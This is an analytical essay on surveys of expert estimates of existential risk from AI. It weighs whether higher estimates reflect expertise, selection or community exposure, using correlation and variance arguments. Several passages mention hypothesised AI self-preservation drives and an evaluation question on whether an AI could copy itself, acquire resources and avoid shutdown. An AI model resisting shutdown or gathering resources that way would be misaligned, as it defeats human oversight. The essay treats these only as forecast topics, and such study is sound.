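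Agreement with this statement isn't a risk estimate, because it also depends on what people hear others claim. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could agree that the risk is overstated if the most vocal people they hear put it at 99%, and someone who puts it at 2% could disagree if their colleagues dismiss the risk entirely.

Two other comparisons show the same pattern. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Among those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

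### Seven safety researchers

Field's sample included a few people who work on AI safety, most of them from the ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field was also a fellow. They agreed much less than the other respondents that catastrophic risks are overstated, with an average score of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

The sample included very few safety researchers. The published occupation shares, including 9.3% for safety researchers, match a total of 86 people, eight of whom worked on safety. The safety researchers' nine average scores are all whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7), so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

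A small group of safety researchers can create a correlation between familiarity and worry in the whole sample, because they know the field's vocabulary and are much more worried than other people. This can happen even if reading about safety makes no difference to anyone outside the group.

Suppose familiarity and worry are unrelated among safety researchers, and also unrelated among everyone else. The difference between the two groups would still produce a correlation of

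*r* = −*p*(1 − *p*) × *F* × *W* ÷ (*s* × *t*)

where *p* is the share of safety researchers, *F* is how much higher their average familiarity is, *W* is how much lower their average agreement with the statement is, and *s* and *t* are the standard deviations of familiarity and agreement, which measure how widely people's answers vary. The survey gives *p* as about 0.09 and *t* as 1.19. *W* is 1.76, because academics and people in industry together averaged about 3.33. The other two numbers are assumptions. If safety researchers scored two points higher on familiarity, and the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3, then

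*r* = −0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.76 ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.19

The assumed 1.3 fits the rest of the survey, in which 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The two-point gap is more of a guess, so the next table includes other values. Its last column shows how strong the relationship within each group would have to be for the total to match Field's −0.23.

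| Safety researchers' lead in familiarity | Correlation from the difference between groups | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| 2 points | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| 2.5 points | −0.23 | 0 |

Seven people, most of them probably from one fellowship, may therefore account for most of Field's correlation. The safety researchers could still be right, and could have learned from their reading. But the difference between them and everyone else is the correlation between belief and experience that needs explaining, so it can't also be evidence for one of the explanations. Field's result would be more informative if worry also rose with familiarity with the terms among ordinary machine-learning researchers, who don't need them for their work.

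Answers to the question about turning AIs off give a hint that it does. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have answered 4 or 5. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That is half the rate among people who knew less, but the sample is too small to show whether the pattern is real. If two more of the 19 had agreed, the rate would have been 32%.

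Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and split the sample by occupation partly for this reason. The split helps with the average scores, which the paper lists by occupation, but not with the correlations, which cover everyone together. Anyone with the individual answers could recalculate the correlations without the safety researchers.

### Knowing the term and knowing the idea

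A low score for familiarity with instrumental convergence may mean only that someone doesn't know the name. The idea is simple enough for people to come up with themselves, and machine-learning researchers may have met it under a different name. Most of Field's respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

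The 2023 ESPAI tested the idea without naming it, by giving respondents a short argument that includes it from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to AI Impacts, 54% of the 1,322 people who answered said the argument points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said the problem wasn't real or wasn't important.

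However, only 31% thought working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Most AI researchers seem to take the argument seriously when they read it, without concluding that it should change their priorities. This weakens the claim that they give low estimates because they have never heard the case for concern. They may have heard it and judged the danger distant, unlikely or manageable. Someone who reads much more of the literature might still change their mind, but not knowing a term is poor evidence that they would.

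Field's scale measures familiarity with phrases such as "coherent extrapolated volition", which people mostly learn from blogs, courses and colleagues in the AI safety community. People who score highly have therefore read more of the arguments, but they have probably also spent more time among people who believe them.

### Experience in machine learning

In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the 671 respondents asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking mainly of the public. But if misunderstanding also explains researchers' concerns, those who work more deeply in ML should give lower risk estimates.

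The ESPAI's results on seniority give some evidence on this. The table shows the percentage of each group that put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more in the five-way question.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 5 years in their current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years | 48.0% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
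| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |

The share falls steadily with years in the field, and is almost ten points lower among those with at least 20 years' experience than in the whole sample. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun would expect a fall. But people who started a PhD by 2003 had also been doing research for about 20 years by 2023, and their share was 54.7%, only three points below the whole sample. If the decline were large and real, these two measures of roughly the same seniority should agree more closely.

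The groups also overlap, since everyone with 20 years in the field is counted in the rows for 10 and 5 years too. The three rows are therefore not separate results. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. They don't give the number of people in each row, and the most senior groups may have been very small. If 40 people had at least 20 years' experience, for example, the margin of error on the 48% would be about 15 points in either direction, enough to include the figure for the whole sample.

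Grace and colleagues also checked whether seniority affects when people expect machines to outperform humans at every task. Neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect. Those tests covered only 208 and 229 people, with each sample split into four groups, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The tests also concern timing, and a researcher could expect such machines soon without expecting them to be dangerous.

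Field's finding that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less machine learning may again come from the safety researchers, who were by far the most worried group and were less familiar than others with the harder concepts. Familiarity with these concepts is also an imperfect measure of practical experience. Everyone knew more than the name of machine-learning algorithms, and nearly everyone did for logistic regression, so the scale depended mainly on two other terms, both from university courses. One was Markov random fields, a type of statistical model that someone training chatbots could go years without using.

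Even if estimates fall with experience in machine learning, selection and exposure could explain it. Alarmed researchers may leave for safety work, and those who stay have mostly unalarmed colleagues. People who entered the field 20 years ago also formed their first opinions when AI could do very little, and they may not have changed them since.

### What the rises are worth

A small rise with depth of safety work is likely under any of the explanations, so it should hardly change a reader's view of which is right. The size of the rise is more informative. In ESPAI, the median of 9% among AI researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI is much closer to their colleagues' 5% than to the 25% at the Summit on Existential Security. The odds at 9% are less than double those at 5%, while the odds at 25% are about six times as high. The comparison is rough, because the Summit poll took place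 more than two years later and asked a different question.

If it is even roughly right, thinking about the subject doesn't bring ordinary AI researchers close to the specialists' views. Expertise, selection and exposure could each explain the rest of the gap. Neither survey gives separate estimates for experienced machine-learning researchers who have studied the safety literature closely but never joined the field.

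## Whether independently trained experts converge

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it, but the survey cannot show why. Agreement between experts could also be evidence for the expertise explanation, but only if they reached their estimates independently.

### When agreement is evidence

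In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He argued that counting the experts on each side can be worthless. If a guru's followers accept whatever he teaches, they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. A follower's agreement is evidence only if she was more likely to accept the claim if it was true than if it was false.

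Suppose a follower accepts 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of his false ones. When she accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 1.5. If ten such followers each check the claim without knowing what the others think, and all accept it, the odds rise by a factor of 58.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that few real experts follow anyone so blindly. An expert who relies on a colleague can still judge whether the colleague is reliable, look out for reasons to doubt the claim, and take responsibility for accepting it. Lackey concluded that the number of experts who agree can matter even when their beliefs share a source.

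Most people who work on AI risk probably resemble Lackey's experts more than Goldman's followers. Many trained in subjects such as mathematics or philosophy that teach people to look for flaws in arguments. However, their acceptance of the argument for high risk is informative only if they might have rejected it. People who reject it may leave the field, so a survey of those who remain could find wide agreement whether they had checked the argument or simply followed others.

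### How many judgements a group is worth

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and blind imitation. Statisticians describe the position of a group on this scale by the correlation between its members' errors. For a risk estimate, the error is the distance from the estimate that someone would reach by using all the available evidence well. Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same error. If the errors are of similar size, the average of *n* people's estimates is as accurate as the average of

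*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for *m*. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent estimates has an error with variance σ² ÷ *m*, and the average of *n* correlated estimates has an error with variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that however many people join the group, it is never worth more than 1 ÷ ρ independent judgements.

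The next table applies the formula to the 59 people in the Summit on Existential Security poll and the 1,321 AI authors who answered the ESPAI's general question in 2023.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Value of 59 people | Value of 1,321 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,321 | none |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

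If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the survey of AI authors provides about as much information as the poll of Summit attendees, although it has 22 times as many respondents. Nobody knows the real correlations, because measuring them would require knowing the right answer. The authors' errors are probably less correlated than the attendees', because the authors have more varied backgrounds and most of them rarely discuss extinction. If the correlation is 0.05 for the authors and 0.3 for the attendees, the survey is equivalent to about 20 independent judgements and the poll to about 3.

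That would still not settle whom to believe, because the formula doesn't account for the quality of the judgements. The average of three good judgements can be more accurate than the average of 20 poor ones. With these numbers, the attendees' average would be more accurate if a typical attendee's error were less than about 40% as large as a typical author's.

How closely a group agrees doesn't reveal the correlation either. The variance of answers within a group averages σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the error variance that members don't share. Members therefore agree closely if their errors are small, or if their errors are large but nearly all shared.

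### Agreement among language models

The closest agreement on AI risk in any survey is among large language models, which are far from independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the ESPAI's general question, word for word, in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 points among the 1,321 AI researchers surveyed.

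Kauk cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgements, so their agreement is less remarkable than it would be among human experts who had trained separately. In Kauk's view, the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include published polls of experts, and developers' choices in aligning the models. Of the explanations that accompanied the answers, 18% mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. Models released from 5 March 2026 onwards agreed even more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5. Kauk suggests that the newer models may share more training data or have been aligned by similar methods. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.9, all 241 together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent judgements.

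One result looks a little like an effect of expertise. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% at $16, and expensive models tend to be more capable. More capable models may assess the danger better, or they may reproduce more of what worried people have written. Kauk proposes testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. The equivalent for people would be to ask newcomers for an estimate before they hear anyone else's.

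### Spread and region among AI authors

AI researchers have not converged. In 2023 their answers to the general question ran from 0% to 100%, and the middle half covered 19 percentage points, although the median was only 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that when respondents give very different answers, few of them can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. The average's accuracy depends on how much of the error people share, because shared errors don't cancel out in a large sample.

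The survey also recorded where respondents took their first degree, a rough way to find people who trained separately. The median estimate for extinction was 10% among those who studied in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe. On the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run effects of very capable machines, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region.

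The Asian group's other answers were not especially pessimistic. Compared with the North American group, its median was higher for an extremely good outcome (15% versus 10%) and lower for an outcome that is bad on balance (10% versus 15%). The group also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. As with the respondents who had thought more about advanced AI, this may be why its risk estimate is higher only when the question doesn't assume such machines will exist.

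Wording alone can produce a difference as large as that between 5% and 10%. A separate random group of respondents gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI causing it in any way. The narrower event can't be more likely, so many respondents probably didn't have a settled estimate before they read the question. Five per cent is also a convenient answer for anyone who thinks a disaster unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out. Similar medians across regions could mean that people reached the same judgement separately, or that they chose the same round number.

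Region is also weak evidence of separate training. All the respondents had published at the same six venues, and they probably learned from many of the same papers. Some of those with a first degree from Asia will have earned their doctorates in North America or Europe. The regional medians show that the typical estimate is not limited to one part of the world, but not that people reached it independently.

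### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

AI researchers disagreed about the danger long before anyone studied it for a living. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

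Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, well before AI risk was a mainstream concern. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The percentages in the fourth column are means, so they can't be compared with the ESPAI medians.

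| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median year by which such machines are as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% | 2050 |
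| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% | 2050 |

The groups roughly agreed on when such machines would arrive, with medians only ten years apart, but their estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome differed by up to a factor of four. Different expectations about the pace of progress therefore can't explain much of the gap.

Two pairs of groups gave similar estimates. The most cited authors gave 8% and the Greek researchers gave 6%. These groups differed in seniority and mostly in nationality, and they probably had little contact, so their agreement looks fairly independent. The two conference groups gave 18% and 24%, despite having different views of AI. According to Müller and Bostrom, people at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that progress would be easy, while those at the other conferences were committed to building general AI.

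Müller and Bostrom call one pair of groups "theoretical" and the other "technical", but they report that the vast majority of participants in the conferences on general AI did technical work. Both conference groups were also linked to Müller, who had organised the philosophy conference and, with Nick Bostrom, had organised one of the conferences on general AI and hosted the other. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was then writing a book about superintelligence and its dangers. The invitation named both men and mentioned the book.

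Between half and two-thirds of the people who attended these conferences replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. The conference groups may have given higher estimates because they had thought more about the question, because such conferences attract worried people, or because participants had heard the same talks. The low estimates from the other two groups could also come from shared habits of thought, since both groups worked mainly on conventional technical problems. Those estimates are also imprecise, because they rest on only 26 and 29 replies. In 2013, then, the conference groups agreed with each other on about 20%, and the other two groups agreed on about 7%.

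### Why discussion did not bring people together

If people disagree because they know different things, their estimates should move closer together when they share what they know. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that makes this precise. If two rational people have the same prior probabilities, and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates, then those estimates must be the same.

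*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters in the XPT materially moved the other side in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. This suggests that neither side treated the other's estimates as strong evidence. Aumann's theorem does not imply that either side was irrational, because it assumes shared priors and the participants started from different ones. The tournament's short-term questions later gave neither side a reason to put more weight on the other's estimates, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

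Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly on distant questions where they will never be confronted with the right answer. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, possibly because most of the people they normally talk to are as worried as they are.

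### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, which brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

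The main question was narrower than the usual risk estimate. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the control of machines would not count.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
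|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Probability of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Probability of severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

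The concerned group's median fell by about 5 percentage points and the sceptics' rose by only 0.02, in each case a fifth of its starting value. This narrowed the gap from about 25 points to about 20. The discussion did not cause all of the change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

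The sceptics' low estimates don't seem to come from ignorance of the arguments. They spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he knew of no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. This counts against the claim that most low estimates are first impressions, although the 11 sceptics were unusually diligent and so not typical of people who give low estimates.

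The concerned and sceptical participants agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. Both groups thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work would very probably exist by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities that extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being would happen within 1,000 years. The concerned participants thought most of this danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries.

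Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences behind these forecasts. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things.

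The groups looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. According to Karger, the sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below the concerned group's 20%.

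Another informative question was whether a participant's peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was most likely informative because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. That is a sensible way to learn, but it makes estimates within each group depend on one another, so if one respected member makes a mistake, the others may follow.

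### What the collaboration could not separate

The two groups in the collaboration differed in community as well as expertise. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider community of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its members have been prominent in work on AI risk. The concerned participants may have given higher estimates because they knew more about AI or because they belonged to this community, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Doing so would have required AI experts with no ties to effective altruism and superforecasters with close ties to it.

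Two of the sceptics were domain experts, so expertise doesn't always lead to worry. We can't tell from this study how often it does, since the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The groups may also have differed in personality. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as a sign that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences.

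Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't usually end with one side converting the other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample includes only people who finished a collaboration, so it may overstate how successful these projects are. Participants in most of them could presumably run an experiment on the point in dispute, an advantage the AI project lacked. Given that record, the small movement on AI risk is weak evidence about which side is right.

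### Converts from outside the field

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known experts who may have come to worry about AI risk independently. Both had worked on neural networks for decades before they became prominent in warning about AI risk in 2023, the year Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Neither entered AI because he feared it or needed a job in AI safety, and both had worked for years among colleagues who mostly dismissed the worry. Selection and exposure would probably have kept such people sceptical, so their concern is more informative than that of someone who joined a safety organisation at 22.

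By Goldman's standard, their earlier lack of alarm also counts in their favour. People who accept an argument the first time they hear it might have accepted a bad one too. Someone who was unconvinced for a long time has shown that they can resist the argument, so their eventual agreement is better evidence that the argument has improved or that events have made it more convincing.

However, Hinton and Bengio are not independent of each other. They belonged to the same small circle of researchers who kept working on neural networks when the approach was unfashionable. They reacted to the same advances in AI within the same year, and they now make largely the same arguments that AI safety researchers had developed earlier. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their two judgements carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Reacting to the same advances would be a weakness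 only if those advances were misleading, for example if fluent language made the systems look more capable than they were.

Famous converts are also much more visible than people who considered the same arguments and were not persuaded. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, had much the same training, saw the same advances and kept his estimate near zero. He is famous enough to be noticed, but a less prominent researcher who spent a month on the subject and decided the risk was small would probably not make the news.

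The ESPAI better shows how AI researchers in general reacted, because its 2022 and 2023 waves fell on either side of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median answer to the general question was 5% both times. The mean was 15.7% among 149 respondents in 2022 and 16.2% among 1,321 in 2023. Yet over the same period, the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The advances that coincided with Hinton's and Bengio's public alarm led AI researchers, on average, to expect powerful AI sooner, but did not noticeably raise their risk estimates.

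## Whether estimates follow subfield or community

If expertise explains the higher estimates, people who have read equally widely about AI risk should give similar estimates whatever their topic or colleagues, whereas exposure and selection on worry both predict large differences between communities. A fair test therefore compares people with equal depth of reading to see whether their estimates vary more by subfield or by community.

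### Measuring how much a group matters

The variance of a set of estimates is the average squared distance from their mean. It splits exactly into the variance between the group averages and the average variance within the groups, with each group weighted by its size. The importance of a grouping is

share between groups = variance between group averages ÷ total variance

The share is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

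In an invented example, 100 safety researchers know the literature equally well. Half belong to a community whose average risk estimate is 30%, and half to one whose average is 10%. Within each community, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Each community's average is 10 points from the overall average of 20%, so the variance between communities is 10², or 100. The variance within them is also 100, so community accounts for half of the total variance.

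If we divide the same 100 people by subfield and find that technical researchers average 21% and policy researchers 19%, each subfield is only 1 point from the overall average. The variance between subfields is then 1 out of a total of 200, or 0.5%. People with equal knowledge would disagree mostly along community lines, which would be hard to explain by knowledge alone. The result still wouldn't show whether the communities had attracted people with different views or changed their members' views.

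Small groups differ by chance even when membership has no effect. If *n* people are split into *k* groups at random, the share of variance between groups averages (*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1). For three groups among 44 people, that is about 5%.

### Academia, industry and technical subfields

Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers in universities and in companies gave the same median risk estimate, 5%, in the 2023 ESPAI. Those in industry were slightly more hopeful about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Their median probability was 12.75% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for one that was good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

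Academia and industry could have different averages even though their medians were equal. The standard deviation of all answers to the general question about extinction was 23 points, so if the two groups were the same size and their averages differed by 5 points, place of work would account for only about 1% of the variance. In Field's survey, too, academics and people in industry gave similar answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while the few safety researchers answered very differently from both.

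People whose employers sell AI were no less worried than professors. This doesn't show that money has no effect on researchers' estimates, because both groups had published at the same conferences, and many professors consult for companies or expect their students to work for them. The comparison is also more informative about employers than about subfields.

There is much less evidence about technical subfields, such as computer vision, robotics or language processing. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to study whether progress had sped up during people's careers. In 2022 they invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. They came closer to a test of subfields in 2023, when they added four other venues and so brought in researchers from more specialties. Where they checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar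 opinions to the full sample.

This check is weaker than it sounds, because those authors were also part of the full sample, and that overlap makes the two results more alike. Comparing them with authors from the four added venues would have been more informative. Grouping by venue is also crude, since each of these conferences accepts papers from many subfields. A researcher who builds systems that pursue goals over many steps presumably has more relevant evidence about loss of control than one who improves medical scans. If their estimates were the same, that would mean either that the evidence is weak or that both researchers were answering from general impressions.

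### A panel of 272 risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a wider range of specialists than the surveys of AI authors. Its 272 panellists came from 37 countries and included lawyers, security specialists and policy advisers. Each had to have worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

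For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe by September 2030, assuming that nobody took new measures to prevent it, so these are not risk estimates in the usual sense. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The table shows the five risks that the panel judged most severe.

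| Risk | Experts who rated it | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% |

Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so specialists in dangerous capabilities and specialists in misinformation were answering different questions. The 120 dangerous-capabilities specialists in the top row may appear more worried because they are more pessimistic or because their subject is more dangerous. Separating these explanations would require each group to rate the same risk.

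The groups also overlap a great deal. Across all 24 risks there were 2,296 claims of expertise, more than eight per person. Many of the people who rated dangerous capabilities must also have rated several of the other risks, which makes the groups look more alike than true subfields would. The rounds of feedback could also have brought the answers closer together by the last round, either because people learned from one another's reasons or because they moved towards the average on their screens.

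One question asked all panellists to choose, from the whole list, the three risks that most worried them for the next five years. About 22% chose dangerous capabilities, although 44% of the panel claimed expertise on that subject. Unless those experts were much less likely to answer, about half of them or more must have left it out of their three. So people evidently don't always rank the danger they work on among their greatest worries.

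Of the 227 panellists who named a type of organisation, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at leading AI companies. The published estimates are broken down by risk but not by type of employer. The data are public, so anyone could compare the groups, but a comparison that relied on nine people from the leading companies would mean little.

### Disagreement within AI safety

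A small survey from May 2021 shows how much people who work on AI risk can differ. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies alignment, sent two questions to about 117 people, 44 of whom replied. The people he asked worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, academic centres in Oxford and Berkeley, or the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI.

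One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This covers more than extinction or loss of control, since the future could fall far short of its potential even if people survived and stayed in control. The table gives the answers by affiliation.

| Affiliation given | Respondents | Mean | Median |
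|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All | 44 | 40% | 30% |

These averages give a variance between the three groups of about 264 squared percentage points. If we assume the standard deviation of all 44 answers was between 25 and 30 points, affiliation accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the total variance. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

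Everyone who replied was supposed to be a researcher on long-term AI topics, so differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 28% and 80%. MIRI's researchers may have understood something the others had missed, or the reverse. But both groups had access to the same public arguments, and at least one group's average must be far from the truth, even though its members worked full time on the subject among intelligent colleagues.

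Only five people from MIRI replied, however, and others there may have thought differently. Part of the difference may also come from how people define "existential catastrophe". When readers discussed the results, Bensinger said that losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could otherwise reach would count as one, while others thought the term meant losing most of the future's potential. Colleagues who talk every day may come to share definitions as well as beliefs, and people with a broader definition will give a higher probability even if they expect the same events.

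Bensinger also asked what kind of work people did. Among respondents who named MIRI, OpenAI or one of the academic centres as their affiliation, 10 of the 15 technical safety researchers put the probability of such a loss from too little technical safety research above 10%, compared with 1 of the 4 strategy researchers. This fits the idea that technical work makes people more worried, but also the idea that people who fear a technical failure choose technical work. With such small groups, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in six.

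The total for these 19 people was 11, or 58%. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations and DeepMind would give answers above 10% to a similar question. He thought that the field had probably changed since then, but the result also cast doubt on his original claim. Although he was at the centre of the field, he had apparently overestimated how worried his colleagues were, as the most worried participants in the XPT did. If newcomers are drawn towards a norm, they may be following a mistaken impression of what their colleagues think.

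### How much the choice of respondents matters

In 2020, another team surveyed 75 alignment and long-term strategy researchers, some of them from the same organisations as Bensinger's respondents, including MIRI and the academic centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The median and mean in Bensinger's survey were 30% and 40%, although he asked only about AI systems that fail to do what people intend.

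Some of the difference comes from who answered. Five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in Bensinger's survey were from MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Without those five, the mean in Bensinger's survey would fall from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%.

Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents who see a long list of small numbers may think a small number is normal. Bensinger's respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI and may have known that he considered the risk high. Some had been following an online discussion in which he argued that it was.

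Specialists may also have felt social pressure to give lower estimates. One person who took the 2020 survey later recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when they expected colleagues they respected to answer 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but others may not have.

Two surveys of much the same field therefore produced medians that differed by a factor of three. This is a reason for caution when comparing communities across different surveys, including when comparing AI authors with attendees of the Summit on Existential Security.

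### The spread at the Summit

The Summit's 59 respondents disagreed about as much as ordinary AI researchers do. The standard deviation of their answers was 24.2 points, compared with 23 points among AI authors in 2023. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

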